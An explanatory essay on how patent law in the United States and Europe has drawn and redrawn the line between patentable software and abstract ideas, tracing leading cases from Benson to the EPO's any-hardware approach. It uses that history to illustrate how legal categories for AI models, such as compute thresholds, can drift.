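# How legal categories for software and AI erode: lessons from patent law

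## Patents, legal categories and how a boundary drifts

Patent law gives inventors exclusive rights over technical inventions but not over abstract ideas. For more than fifty years, courts and patent offices in the United States and Europe have tried to decide which of the two a given piece of software is. Applicants learned to describe the same software in whatever terms would pass, judges and officials moved the line, and applicants changed their descriptions again. Legislators now face a similar problem with artificial intelligence (AI). Their laws sort AI models and systems into classes, some with heavy duties and some with almost none, which gives developers a reason to prefer the lighter classes. How far the patent experience applies to AI depends on the kind of line legislators draw and on what can move it.

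### What a patent is and how an office tests one

A patent gives its owner an exclusive right to an invention, generally for 20 years from the application date. WIPO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide from the United Nations agency for intellectual property, describes this as an exchange. The inventor publishes enough detail for a person with ordinary skill in the field to reproduce the invention, and in return nobody else may make, use, sell or import it without the owner's consent. The reasoning is that inventors would otherwise keep useful discoveries secret to stop rivals from copying them for free. No worldwide patent exists, so an invention can be patented in one country and refused a patent in another.

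Suppose a company has written a program that finds the quickest route for a delivery van. Its patent would contain a long description, usually with drawings, but its legal force would come from the claims, the numbered sentences that define what the owner may stop others from doing. A claim to the van program might cover a method of planning deliveries in which a computer stores the address of each stop, calculates the travel time between every pair of stops, selects the order with the shortest total time, and displays that order on a screen in the van. Every element narrows the right. A rival whose program reads the stops aloud, with no screen, has a good argument that the claim does not cover it. If the claim left out the screen, it would cover more rivals, but it would also be more likely to cover something that already existed.

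The applicant writes the claims. Inventors can generally do this themselves, but WIPO strongly advises getting help from a patent attorney because drafting claims takes legal skill. So the party that wants the patent picks the words that an official then uses to classify the invention.

USPTO's *2103 Patent Examination Process*, part of the examiners' manual at the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), sets out what happens next. The examiner reads the description to learn what the invention does, splits each claim into its elements and gives the words their broadest reasonable meaning. (The manual quotes a court on why this stage matters: "the name of the game is the claim.") After that comes a search of the prior art, which means everything already known in the field. The claim then has to pass several tests:

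- Patent eligibility, or whether the claim covers the kind of thing that can have a patent at all. A delivery plan that somebody works out in their head would have trouble here.
- Clear description, so that a skilled reader could build the invention and can tell where the claim ends.
- Novelty. An older program that takes all four steps defeats the van claim.
- Non-obviousness, which Europeans call inventive step. If older planners printed the order of stops on paper, a skilled programmer would hardly need to be inventive to put it on a screen.

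Under the manual, words that only state an intended use, such as "for grocery deliveries", may not narrow a claim, so an examiner can disregard some relabelling. But examiners should also, where practicable, tell the applicant how to overcome a refusal. The applicant can then use that advice to rewrite the claim and try again.

### Why software strains the exclusions

The US patent statute allows patents on any new and useful process, machine, manufacture or composition of matter. It doesn't list any excluded subjects; judges created the exclusions. In *Gottschalk v. Benson* (1972), the US Supreme Court said that mental processes and abstract intellectual concepts cannot be patented because they are "the basic tools of scientific and technological work". All researchers need these tools, and the owner of a patent on one could charge them all for using it. The abstract-idea exclusion is now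 the usual ground for refusing US software and business-method claims.

Article 52 of the European Patent Convention, a treaty of 1973, lists things that do not count as inventions, including mathematical methods, methods of doing business and programs for computers, but only where a patent relates to those things "as such". In *Aerotel Ltd v Telco Holdings Ltd* (2006), the English Court of Appeal looked for the reason behind the list and found "no evident underlying purpose". The negotiators had debated each item separately, added "as such" to all of them, and left the details to the European Patent Office (EPO) and national judges. The court guessed that the legislators may have thought patents on computer programs unnecessary because copyright already protected them. But copyright is narrower, covering the text of a program and not the underlying idea, so a rival could write new code for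 the same way of routing vans. Judges who must fit a new case into an old category usually ask what the category is for, and the treaty gives them very little evidence of that.

Software makes this worse because one procedure can be accurately described in several ways. The van-routing program is mathematics, since it finds the order of visiting a set of points that gives the smallest total distance. It is a business method, since it saves a courier firm wages and fuel. It is also a machine, since a computer running the program is a physical object set up to do a particular job. A lawyer can write a patent claim around any of these descriptions without changing the code.

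The computer scientist Donald Knuth (2009) thought it hopeless to separate mathematical from non-mathematical algorithms. In a letter that he first sent to the US patent commissioner in 1994 and later resubmitted to the EPO, he wrote that "every algorithm is as mathematical as anything could be", and he compared the courts' attempt to draw the distinction with the Indiana legislature's attempt to fix the value of pi by law. His argument is strong against a line between one algorithm and another, but weaker against a line that depends on what an algorithm does in the world. Engineers can describe a bridge in equations too, and that doesn't make the bridge mathematics. But an examiner can consider the physical bridge apart from its description, whereas with software the examiner has mostly the description.

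Courts still struggle to decide when software is eligible for a patent. In *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026), the UK Supreme Court discarded the four-step test from *Aerotel*. It treated a neural network as a series of mathematical operations and as a computer program, but still let the claim past the eligibility stage because the network has to run on some kind of hardware. That was enough for technical character, which European law requires of an invention. The European Patent Office's boards of appeal do not explicitly define technical character, according to the office's *Concept of technical character in the case law*.

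Demand for patents also strains the boundary. The Court of Appeal noted that by 2006 the head of the UK patent office had gone from one or two hearings a year on business methods and computer programs to about four a week. The judges blamed an "arms race". They said that once US courts had allowed such patents, any firm whose competitors were getting them had to apply for its own everywhere.

### Four kinds of test

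Officials outside patent law classify software too. Suppose route-planning software is sending vans down quiet residential streets, and the city council decides that "major" planners need a licence. The council then has to define "major", which it can do by form, effect, a measured quantity or purpose.

A test of form depends on what a product consists of or how it appears on paper. For example, the council might license every planner that comes as a device fixed to the dashboard. A patent examiner who checks only whether a claim mentions a computer is also applying a test of form.

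Under a test of effect, the council would look at what the planner does when it runs, and license it if it moves vans onto residential streets. European patent examiners use a test of this kind. Under the European Patent Office's *Programs for computers*, a program is not excluded from patentability if it produces a "further technical effect" when run on a computer.

A definition based on a measured quantity uses a number in place of a judgement. For example, the council might license any planner that makes more than a million comparisons to plan one round. In 2010, the US Department of Energy similarly defined a "small electric motor" as one with an output between 0.25 and 3 horsepower. That example comes from *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI on how lawmakers might define the most advanced AI models.

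Under a test of purpose, the council would license planners sold for commercial deliveries, but not the same program when a family uses it on holiday.

The council is worried about traffic in residential streets. Only the test of effect measures that directly, and it requires sensors, time and a planner already in service. The number of comparisons is a proxy, an easily checked feature that stands in for the one that matters. It is two steps removed from traffic, since more comparisons tend to mean better shortcuts, and better shortcuts tend to mean more vans in back streets. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes the same two layers in AI law, where training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) stands in for what the model can do, which stands in for risk. Definitions with several such layers easily stop serving their purpose,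 partly because of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

AI laws define capability-based categories by what a model can do, or by a proxy such as training compute. They define use-based categories by the purpose for which someone supplies or uses a system. The same model can therefore fall inside a use-based category when an employer uses it to screen job applicants and outside that category when a cook asks it for recipes.

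### Four ways a boundary drifts

Boundary drift is a change over time in what a legal category covers in practice, whether or not its wording changes. Suppose the council adopts the million-comparison limit and twenty planners need a licence. Five years later, only eight do. The drop could have several quite different causes.

One is redescription, or changing the words used for a product without changing the product. A numerical limit leaves little room for this. A company might claim that its planner handles a morning round and an afternoon round, each under a million comparisons, when the code still does a single calculation. If the council had chosen a test of purpose, the company could have avoided it more easily by taking the word "courier" off its website and selling the same program as a travel aid.

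Redesign means changing the product itself, for example by capping the company's planner at 999,999 comparisons. If the capped planner finds fewer back-street shortcuts, the council has got what it wanted without issuing a licence. The cap is evasion if the planner finds the same shortcuts with fewer comparisons, because the residents are no better off.

A proxy can also fail when nobody is trying to evade the rule. A van with ten stops can visit them in 3,628,800 different orders, and a planner that tries every order is well over the limit. A standard technique, dynamic programming, finds the same best order in roughly 100,000 steps. Programmers would adopt it for speed even if the council had set no limit, and their planners would then fall outside the category while still finding the best order.

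The authority itself may also move the line. The council may raise the limit to five million, or its lawyers may decide that "comparison" no longer includes some step. In the second case, the text of the rule stays the same, so an outsider who reads it won't notice the change.

The fall from twenty licences to eight looks the same in each case, but the remedies differ. An inspector can detect redescription by checking the code rather than relying on the label. Fines don't work against dynamic programming, so the number in the rule has to change.

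Real categories often drift for several reasons at once. In the 1990s and early 2000s, the US government restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined by how many millions of theoretical operations they could perform per second. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* recounts that ordinary commercial computers soon became fast enough to make the definition obsolete, and the Clinton administration had to raise the threshold repeatedly to avoid harming American manufacturers. Technical change expanded this category, whereas it shrank the one in the van example. Later the measure itself became outdated, and the controls were "ineffective at best" for several years.

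The electric motors example shows that a category's boundary can depend on who interprets the statute. A manufacturers' association sued over the 2010 definition, arguing that a motor of more than 1 horsepower is too powerful to be "small". In 2011 the court found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the department's interpretation. The US Supreme Court has since ended that kind of deference, so a court reading the same statute today would decide for itself which interpretation is better, and might well draw the line elsewhere.

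### Rules and standards

The council could have avoided numbers and required a licence for any planner that "causes unreasonable traffic in residential streets". Lawyers call that a standard, and the million-comparison limit a rule. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, whereas a court or an official decides what a standard requires afterwards. Kaplow treats the level of detail as a separate question, since both rules and standards can be simple or elaborate.

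Rules typically take more work to create, because somebody has to do the research up front. Standards take more work to use, because every company has to guess what a word like "unreasonable" will mean and every judge has to work it out. Kaplow adds that when people can easily find out how a rule applies to them, they are more likely to act in line with it than with a standard whose content is decided only after they have acted.

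To illustrate the trade-off, suppose the numerical limit takes 500 hours for the council to work out and one hour per planner to apply, while the standard takes 20 hours to write and 13 hours per planner to apply. For *n* planners, the rule takes 500 + *n* hours in total and the standard takes 20 + 13*n*. The totals are equal at 40 planners, and above that the rule takes less time.

Patent eligibility in the United States works as a standard rather than a rule, and officials apply it in a very large number of decisions. In guidance in the Federal Register (2019), the government's official journal, the USPTO described the challenge of getting more than 8,500 examiners and administrative judges to apply the test with reasonably consistent results. By the arithmetic above, that many decisions should favour a rule.

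That arithmetic holds only if the council spends the 500 hours once. If better algorithms force it to redo the research every two years, it needs 40 planners every two years to save time overall. A precise limit also makes it easy for a company to plan a redesign that falls just below it. An open standard can cover a new algorithm without amendment, but it gives a good advocate more to argue about, and the company usually knows far more about its product than the official judging it.

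Rules are also slow to amend. US agencies generally have to publish a proposed change to a regulation, invite comments and answer them before the change takes effect. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* estimates that this takes several months to several years. If programmers halve the number of comparisons every year, a limit that takes two years to amend will be off by a factor of four by the time the new one takes effect.

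## United States, 1972 to 2010: software claimed as a machine

Congress last changed the wording of the US eligibility rule in 1952, when it replaced the word "art" with "process". Judges and patent officials later changed how they applied the rule, so a program that had almost no chance of a patent in 1965 had an excellent chance in 1999 and a doubtful one in 2011.

Patent applicants commonly redescribed software as something else before the Supreme Court heard its first software case. In 1966 a presidential commission recommended excluding programs from patents, mainly because the Patent Office had no means of classifying them or searching for earlier ones. The commission also complained that when examiners refused claims to programs, applicants claimed the program as a process, or as a machine "programmed in a given manner", which had "confused the issue further".

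The Court of Customs and Patent Appeals, the specialist court that heard appeals from the patent office until 1982, was more sympathetic to applicants. In *In re Bernhart* (1969), it held that a computer with a new program is physically different from the same computer without it, and so counts as a new or improved machine. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in his dissent in *Diamond v. Diehr* (1981) that, in practice, this let applicants protect a new program by drafting their claims "in apparatus form".

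### Benson, Flook and Diehr

Gary Benson and Arthur Tabbot had a method of converting numbers from binary-coded decimal to ordinary binary. In binary-coded decimal, each decimal digit has its own group of four binary digits, so 53 is 0101 0011. In ordinary binary, 53 is 110101. One of their patent claims named a piece of hardware, a "reentrant shift register", in which the computer would store and move the digits. Another listed only the steps of a "data processing method".

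In 1972 the US Supreme Court rejected both claims. The formula had no substantial practical use except on a digital computer, so a patent on using it on a computer would in effect be a patent on the formula. Naming a register in the claim made no difference. But the justices said they were not ruling out every program patent, and both claims were to processes.

In *In re Johnston* (1974), the patent appeals court approved a claim to a record-keeping machine on the ground that *Benson* covered only processes. Judge Giles Rich dissented because eligibility would then depend on whether an applicant claimed a program as a process or a machine. Twenty years later, he wrote the leading opinion in favour of machine claims. The Supreme Court refused Johnston's patent for a different reason and did not rule on the argument about machines, which the appeals court repeated in 1976.

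Dale Flook's invention was a way of updating alarm limits in oil refining. An alarm goes off when, say, the temperature passes a set limit, but during start-up the normal temperature keeps changing, so the limit has to change too. Flook's formula took a weighted average:

new base = (1 − *F*) × old base + *F* × current reading

The new limit is the new base plus a fixed safety margin. If the old base is 400 degrees, the reading is 425 and *F* is 0.8, the new base is 80 + 340 = 420. With a margin of 50, the alarm limit is 470.

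Unlike Benson's claim, Flook's covered only the catalytic conversion of hydrocarbons, which left the formula free for other uses, and it ended with a step after the calculation, resetting the alarm limit. The Supreme Court still rejected it, 6–3, in *Parker v. Flook* (1978). Stevens, writing for the majority, warned that a competent draftsman could "attach some form of post-solution activity to almost any mathematical formula". He gave the example of the Pythagorean theorem, which would not have become patentable if the application had added a final step applying the result to surveying.

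Stevens treated the formula as if it were already known, then looked for something inventive in the rest of the claim. Refineries already measured temperatures, set alarms and adjusted them by computer, so nothing inventive remained. An applicant therefore gains nothing by adding conventional steps to a formula. Justice Potter Stewart objected in dissent that this approach confused eligibility with novelty, which the statute deals with separately. He supposed that thousands of valid patents contained a step that nobody could patent on its own.

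Stewart's view prevailed three years later. Diehr and Lutton had applied to patent a process for curing synthetic rubber in a heated press. Manufacturers could already work out the curing time from the Arrhenius equation, ln *v* = *CZ* + *x*, where *v* is the time, *Z* the temperature of the mould, *C* a constant for the batch of rubber and *x* a constant for the shape of the mould. But the press cooled by an unpredictable amount whenever workers opened it for loading, so manufacturers estimated the time and often cured the rubber too much or too little. In the new process, a sensor measured the temperature inside the mould, a computer kept recalculating the time, and the press opened when the time was up.

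The Supreme Court held the process eligible by five votes to four. Justice William Rehnquist wrote that examiners must consider a claim as a whole and may not split it into old and new parts and ignore the old ones. Read that way, the claim covered an industrial process that turned raw rubber into a moulded product. Rehnquist repeated the warning about the competent draftsman, but he thought that opening the press was more than a token step. Justices Byron White and Lewis Powell were in the majority in both cases.

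Stevens, now in dissent, saw no difference between Diehr's claim and Flook's. Temperature sensors and automatically opening presses were old, so he thought Diehr and Lutton had added only a way of updating a number, as Flook had. He cited two commentators, Blumenthal and Riter, who had rewritten the Diehr claim in Flook's format. Their version was "an improved method of calculating the cure time", and it ended with a signal from the computer instead of an open press. They concluded that even the lenient appeals court would probably have refused it.

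This is one of the clearest examples of redescription in patent law, because the patentable and unpatentable claims involve the same equation, computer and press. The claims differ slightly in coverage, since a rival who calculates curing times and prints them out would infringe the rewritten claim but not the one the court approved. The patent holder loses little from this difference, because hardly anyone wants a curing time except to open a press. The case rewarded lawyers who started a claim with raw material and ended it with a product.

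The appeals court combined these rulings into the Freeman-Walter-Abele test, named after three of its cases from 1978 to 1982. An examiner first checked whether a claim recited a mathematical algorithm, directly or indirectly. If it did, the second step under *Freeman* was to decide whether the claim would cover every use of the algorithm. After *Flook* ruled that approach out, *Walter* changed this step to looking for physical elements or process steps to which the claim applied the algorithm.

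The inventors in *In re Abele* (1982) had improved the images that CT scanners produce from X-rays. The court rejected a claim that covered calculating how far each data point differed from its surroundings and displaying the result in shades of grey. It approved the next claim, which added only that the data came from X-rays in a CT scanner. The decision gave lawyers a reason to mention in their claims the instrument that produced the data.

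### A new machine and a floppy disk

A digital oscilloscope draws an electrical signal as a line of dots, and steep parts of the line look jagged. Kuriappan Alappat and two colleagues smoothed the line by varying the brightness of nearby dots. On a brightness scale of 0 to 15, their formula gives a dot two rows up a seven-row rise a value of (1 − 2/7) × 15 = 10.7, which rounds to 11. They claimed a "rasterizer" made up of four "means", such as "means for determining the vertical distance" between two points. By statute, "means" refers to the structures described in the patent and their equivalents. The patent described arithmetic circuits, shifters and a memory chip, all familiar parts.

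A three-member appeal panel at the patent office approved the claim. The Commissioner then convened an expanded panel of eight, including himself, and the five new members outvoted the original three to reject the claim. In *In re Alappat* (1994), the Federal Circuit, which had replaced the old appeals court, held that the expanded panel was lawful but reversed its decision. Judge Rich wrote for the majority that the claim covered "a specific machine to produce a useful, concrete, and tangible result".

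Alappat had admitted that an ordinary computer with the right program would also fall within the claim. Rich didn't see this as an obstacle, because programming "creates a new machine" by turning a general-purpose computer into a special-purpose one. The same argument had appeared in *Bernhart* in 1969. Since every new program changes a computer in this sense, a lawyer could now present almost any program as hardware.

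Chief Judge Glenn Archer replied that if a new physical structure were enough, a composer, who can't patent a song, could patent a compact disc of it, because recording a new song gives the disc a new pattern of pits. But a program changes what a computer does, whereas a song leaves the disc player working as before. The patent office adopted that distinction two years later. The distinction doesn't address Archer's main complaint, that Alappat had arranged known circuits to do nothing but solve an equation.

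Under a machine claim, a software company's customers "make" the new machine when they put the program from its disk on a computer. A patent owner would rather sue one software company than thousands of customers, so Gary Beauregard and three co-inventors claimed the storage medium itself, carrying code that made a computer fill in a polygon on a screen. The patent office refused the claim under its printed matter doctrine, by which new text doesn't make the paper underneath it a new invention.

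While Beauregard's appeal was pending, the Commissioner conceded that programs "embodied in a tangible medium, such as floppy diskettes" were eligible. In *In re Beauregard* (1995), the Federal Circuit found no remaining dispute and sent the case back in a short order. Lawyers call claims of this kind Beauregard claims, although the court never approved this way of claiming software, as the law firm Harness IP points out in *Regarding Beauregarding*.

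The patent office turned the concession into general policy in its *Examination Guidelines for Computer-Related Inventions* (1996). A disk carrying a program was usually eligible for a patent, but a program listing alone and music on a compact disc were not. The office also told examiners to stop categorising claims as methods of doing business. Digital Law Online's *Software-Based Inventions*, a legal treatise, says that claiming software as a machine "seems artificial" when the patent really protects a process.

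### State Street and the rush to file

Signature Financial Group owned a patent on a "hub and spoke" system for mutual funds. Several funds, the spokes, pooled their money in one portfolio, the hub, which gave them administrative and tax advantages. Software shared out each day's gains and costs among them. A district court held the patent invalid, and in 1998 the Federal Circuit reversed in *State Street Bank & Trust Co. v. Signature Financial Group, Inc.*

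Rich again wrote the opinion. The main claim was to a data processing system, drafted as a set of "means" and therefore as a machine. The system turned dollar amounts into a final share price, which Rich held was a practical application because the price was a "useful, concrete and tangible result". He also declared that there was no separate exclusion for business methods. In *Alappat* the phrase had described what a specific machine produced. Now producing such a result was enough for patent eligibility, even when the result was a number, like the alarm limit in *Flook*. In *AT&T v. Excel* (1999), the court applied the same reasoning to a method claim with no machine in it.

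According to the law firm Oblon's *Business Method Boot Camp*, calling something a business method patent before 1998 meant saying it was unpatentable, so applicants with business ideas looked for ways around the label. By December 1998, the lawyers Scheinfeld and Bagley (1998) reported in *State Street* that people were saying "Virtually anything is patentable" in courtrooms and conference rooms.

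Applications rose quickly in class 705, the patent office's class for business data processing. The law firm Wiggin and Dana reports just under 1,300 for 1998. The patent office's white paper, *Automated Financial or Management Data Processing Methods*, reports 2,658 for fiscal 1999. eWeek's *The Patent Tsunami* quotes an official's figure of 7,800 for 2000, and the patent law blog Patently-O (2005) covers 2001 to 2004.

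| Year | New applications | Allowed, as a share of those decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | just under 1,300 | |
| 1999 | 2,658 | |
| 2000 | 7,800 | |
| 2001 | 8,700 | 45% |
| 2002 | 6,700 | 26% |
| 2003 | 6,000 | 16% |
| 2004 | 6,300 | 11% |

Applications grew about sixfold in two years. *State Street* doesn't account for all of that growth, because the decision coincided with the internet boom, when many new companies had online business ideas to protect. Filings fell after 2001, when the boom was over but *State Street* was still the law. In 1999 the class accounted for only about 1% of all US applications.

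In March 2000, after protests over patents such as Amazon's on one-click ordering, the patent office announced mandatory searches for class 705 applications and a second review of those an examiner wanted to allow. Patents became harder to get, although the law had not changed. IPWatchdog's *Business Methods by the Numbers* (2012) links this "two-pair of eyes" review to a significant drop in allowances, but dates the review to about 2005, when the allowance rate had already fallen by three-quarters.

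According to Patently-O, the number of applications allowed changed little between 2001 and 2003, from 433 to 495, while the number abandoned rose from 529 to 2,598. Some applicants probably gave up because examiners had become stricter, but others may have run out of money when the boom ended, and the totals don't distinguish between these causes. The allowance rate later recovered to 23.5% in 2010, still half the office-wide 47%, according to the law firm Finnegan (2011).

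### The case for the permissive years

Engineers can build most computations either as a circuit or as a program. Alappat's patent described circuits, but a program could have smoothed the same line. If only the circuit is eligible for a patent, an inventor's rights depend on whether the engineer built the invention in hardware or software. The patent office considered this problem in 1996, when it revised its guidelines to avoid an "artificial distinction" between the two.

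The case for software patents was also economic. In *Flook*, a trade association of software companies told the Supreme Court that a patent could help a small firm get a loan or attract investors, and might "spell the difference between life and death". On this view, a generous eligibility test does little harm because claims must still be new and non-obvious.

The critics also had evidence that the software industry could grow with very little patent protection. One industry estimate before the court in *Flook* valued the programs in use in the United States in 1976 at $43.1 billion, and Stevens quoted a commentator who thought the industry was "growing by leaps and bounds without it". He also noted that everyone who filed a brief, including the patent lawyers, had an interest in the outcome. Another problem was novelty, because an examiner can reject a claim to an old idea only after finding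 the earlier work. The 1966 commission had warned that without reliable searches, granting program patents would amount to "mere registration". The patent office ordered extra searches in 2000, which suggests that the problem remained.

The comparison with circuits is persuasive for Alappat, who made a better oscilloscope, but much weaker for *State Street*. An engineer could also build a circuit to do the fund accounting, but nobody would call it an advance in electronics. The comparison shows that software and hardware deserve the same treatment, but it doesn't show which tasks deserve a patent in either form.

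### Bilski and CyberSource

Bernard Bilski and Rand Warsaw applied for a patent on a way of hedging energy prices, and their main claim mentioned no computer. In their method, a broker sells a commodity such as coal to power plants at one fixed price and buys it from mining companies at another, so that the risks on the two sides cancel out.

In 2008 the Federal Circuit refused the patent application and abandoned the "useful, concrete and tangible result" test. A process now had to be tied to a particular machine or transform a particular article into a different state or thing. The judges took this machine-or-transformation test from older Supreme Court cases. In *Benson*, the justices had called transformation "the clue" to whether a process without a particular machine was patentable, but declined to make it a strict requirement.

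IPWatchdog says the new test made many applications unpatentable because of the drafting techniques lawyers had used years earlier, under the old test. An applicant can amend claims but can't add new matter to the original description, so a lawyer who had left out the hardware in 2000 couldn't add it in 2008. New applications were easier to adapt. Drawing on appeal-board decisions from May and June 2008, the law firm Venable advised clients to include a computer or processor in the body of every software claim, whatever its form, and to tie it to the steps.

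The Supreme Court heard the case as *Bilski v. Kappos* (2010). All nine justices agreed that the claims failed, and the majority held that hedging is an abstract idea. The Federal Circuit had tried to supply something close to a rule with its machine-or-transformation test, but the majority replaced it with a standard, under which the test was only "a useful and important clue". Four justices, led by Stevens, would have excluded business methods altogether.

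*CyberSource v. Retail Decisions* (2011) concerned a method of detecting credit card fraud. The program found other purchases made from the same internet address, built a "map" of the card numbers used there, and used it to judge whether a new purchase was genuine. One claim covered the method and another covered a storage medium with instructions for carrying it out. The Federal Circuit held that a person could do all this with a pen, paper and a list of transactions, so the method was an unpatentable mental process. It then judged the medium claim by the underlying method and rejected it for the same reason. Sixteen years after *Beauregard*, claiming a program as a storage medium no longer made it eligible for a patent if its method was ineligible. The Supreme Court restated the abstract-idea test in *Alice* in 2014.

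### One program, three claims

Take a simple version of the delivery planner, which tries every order of stops and picks the quickest. A lawyer could claim the same code in three ways:

- Method: a method of planning deliveries, comprising receiving the address of each stop, calculating the total travel time for every possible order of the stops, and selecting the order with the lowest total.
- Machine: a route planner comprising means for receiving the address of each stop, means for calculating the total travel time for every possible order of the stops, and means for selecting the order with the lowest total.
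- Medium: a storage medium carrying instructions that cause a computer to receive the address of each stop, calculate the total travel time for every possible order of the stops, and select the order with the lowest total.

These are the likely results on eligibility alone:

| Claim | 1973 | 1999 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Machine | Uncertain | Passes | Uncertain |
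| Medium | Fails | Passes | Fails |

In 1973 the method claim would conflict with *Benson* and with *In re Christensen*, in which the appeals court had just refused a process whose only new element was a formula. Examiners would probably reject the machine claim too, but the applicant could cite *Bernhart* on appeal. The medium claim would look like printed matter.

By 1999 the quickest way to establish that software is eligible for a patent is to show that it produces a useful, concrete and tangible result. The method claim is eligible under *AT&T v. Excel*, the machine claim under *Alappat* and the medium claim under the patent office's guidelines. The applicant would probably file all three, so that the patent could be enforced against users, computer makers and software publishers.

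In 2011, after *CyberSource*, the method claim fails because a person could carry it out on paper, and the medium claim fails with it. The outcome for the machine claim is less certain. *Alappat* is still good law, but the *CyberSource* judges said that it didn't make a mental procedure patentable merely because the claim recited a computer. The result depends largely on whether the application describes particular circuits or just "a computer".

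The claim sets no minimum number of stops, and a person could compare the six possible orders of a three-stop round by hand. A lawyer might therefore amend the claim to require at least ten stops, and argue that nobody could compare every order of such a round by hand. The amendment might also require a satellite receiver that supplies the van's position, because the Federal Circuit upheld claims to a satellite positioning method that couldn't work without a receiver in *SiRF Technology v. ITC* (2010). The amendment would be possible only if the original application had mentioned a receiver and rounds of at least ten stops.

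## The European Patent Office: from an entry test to inventive step

In Europe, the method claim to the van planner would need a much smaller amendment to become eligible. As drafted it isn't eligible, because it doesn't mention a computer or any other equipment. If the lawyer changed its opening words to "a computer-implemented method of planning deliveries", it would be eligible even if the computer was ordinary. But an examiner would almost certainly still refuse it for lack of an inventive step. The EPO arrived at this position between 1986 and 2010 through rulings by its boards of appeal, which review examiners' decisions.

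### Article 52 and the words "as such"

Article 52(1) of the European Patent Convention allows patents for inventions that are new, involve an inventive step and have an industrial application. Article 52(2) lists exclusions, including computer programs, mathematics, business methods, aesthetic creations, presentations of information, and rules for mental acts and games. Article 52(3) limits these exclusions to the listed things "as such".

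The treaty doesn't explain that phrase, and there are at least three ways to read it. It could rule out a claim to a program on its own, but not a claim to a machine or process that uses the program. It could rule out any claim in which a program is the only new thing, whatever else the claim mentions. Or it could rule out only programs that lack technical character, a term that then needs its own definition. The boards have leaned towards each reading at some point.

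In the 1980s and 1990s, examiners mostly asked what was new in a claim, a method known as the contribution approach. The Enlarged Board of Appeal, which settles points of law for the other boards, later illustrated it in opinion G 3/08 with a claim to a cup with a company logo on it (European Patent Office, 2011). Under the contribution approach, cups are old, so the logo is the only contribution, and the examiner refuses the claim as an aesthetic creation or a presentation of information. If the examiner ignores what is old, the claim is to a cup, which is not on the list of exclusions.

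### Vicom and IBM

The first leading software decision, the European Patent Office's *T 0208/84 (Computer-related invention)* (1986), is usually called *Vicom*. To sharpen or smooth a digital image, a computer can replace each point with a weighted sum of the points around it. A large grid of weights requires a lot of arithmetic, so the applicants applied a small grid several times instead. For example, one pass with a 15-by-15 grid takes 225 multiplications per point, while seven passes with a 3-by-3 grid cover the same area with 63.

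The examiners refused a claim to a method of digitally filtering an array of data because it was mathematics. During the appeal, the board member in charge of the case told the applicants that a patent was conceivable if they amended the claims to cover the processing of images. They did, and the board accepted the new claims as eligible. It reasoned that a mathematical method starts and ends with numbers, whereas a technical process changes a physical entity, such as an image stored as an electric signal. A claim to filtering data remained abstract if it did not specify what the data represented.

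In this case, the applicants got the wording that succeeded from the office. They gave up some protection by amending the claim, although the amendment looks like redescription because the calculation stayed the same. A rival who used the same calculation to smooth a table of share prices would not infringe the new claim.

In the 1990s IBM applied to patent a way to recover when a computer fails partway through saving a set of related changes. The application program keeps running while the system repairs the unfinished changes in the background. The examiners accepted claims to the method and to a computer system, but refused two claims to a program that carried out the same steps.

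The appeal led to the European Patent Office's *T 1173/97 (Computer program product)* (1998). Before the hearing, the board told IBM that Article 52 could be understood to exclude every program claimed as such, technical or not. After the hearing, it decided that the exclusion covers only programs without technical character. Every program sends electrical currents through the computer that runs it, so if those currents were enough to give a program technical character, no program would be excluded. The board therefore required a further technical effect, beyond the normal physical interaction between software and hardware. A program might produce that effect outside the computer, by controlling a machine, or inside it, by changing how the computer works.

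Cockbain, a critic of the boards' approach, quotes a claim that IBM eventually obtained, to a "computer program comprising program code means" for performing the method, and calls it a claim to a program as such in the ordinary sense of the words. That seems right as a matter of English, but on that reading IBM could have protected its steps as a method and not as a program, so the exclusion would have depended on the claim's opening words.

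### Any hardware will do

In the European Patent Office's *T 0931/95 (Controlling pension benefits system/PBS PARTNERSHIP)* (2000), known as *Pension Benefit*, the applicant had designed a pension scheme in which a computer uses the number, ages and earnings of a firm's employees to work out contributions, life insurance and benefits. The applicant pointed out that the US patent office had already granted a patent on the system, and it cited *State Street*. The board refused the method claim as a business method, even though the claim mentioned data processing. It said that every human activity uses technical means to some extent, and that using them for a purely economic purpose doesn't make the activity technical.

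But the board held that a computer programmed to do the same calculations was eligible. A computer is a physical object, and Article 52(2) excludes "schemes, rules and methods" for doing business without mentioning apparatus. Judge Rich had objected to the same distinction between processes and machines in *In re Johnston*.

The applicant still got no patent. After finding that the apparatus passed the entry test, the board assessed inventive step by imagining a programmer who already knew the new pension scheme. Businesses commonly used computers by then, so that programmer would have found it obvious to run the scheme on one.

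*Pension Benefit* and *IBM* also ended the contribution approach as a test of eligibility. Under that approach, the office's guidelines had told examiners to "disregard the form or kind of claim", which was a useful defence against clever drafting. The boards abandoned it because Article 52 of the treaty lists "invention" and "new" as separate requirements, so an examiner should be able to say whether something is an invention without knowing what already exists.

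Four years later, in *T 0258/03 (Auction method/HITACHI)* (2004), a European Patent Office board applied that reasoning to methods and overturned the *Pension Benefit* ruling on them. If an examiner may not consider what already exists, the examiner can't dismiss a computer as too commonplace to count. The board therefore held that any method that uses technical means is an invention, and accepted that this would include writing with pen and paper. Lawyers call this the "any hardware" approach.

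In 2006 another board extended it to programs on a storage medium, in a case brought by Microsoft. The *IBM* board had written in 1998 that storing a program on a medium makes no difference to whether the program is excluded. The *Microsoft* board took the opposite view without mentioning that it was departing from *IBM*.

The EPO's president thought that escaping the exclusion was becoming "a formality" and in 2008 referred four questions to the Enlarged Board. The Enlarged Board declined to answer them, because the president may refer a question only when two boards have given conflicting decisions, and it regarded the change between 1998 and 2006 as legitimate development of the law. G 3/08 nevertheless confirms that a claim can avoid the exclusion "merely by explicitly mentioning the use of a computer". It adds that if the program itself is excluded, a claim that specifies no more than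 the program on a computer will always fail for lack of an inventive step. The Enlarged Board knew that many people found this distasteful, but thought the system practicable. (The UK Supreme Court adopted the any-hardware approach in 2026.)

Here the authority itself caused the boundary drift. The list in Article 52 stayed the same, but a program on a disk went from possibly excluded to never excluded. The change may have mattered less to applicants than it seems, since the Enlarged Board noted that nobody had suggested it affected the result in *Microsoft*.

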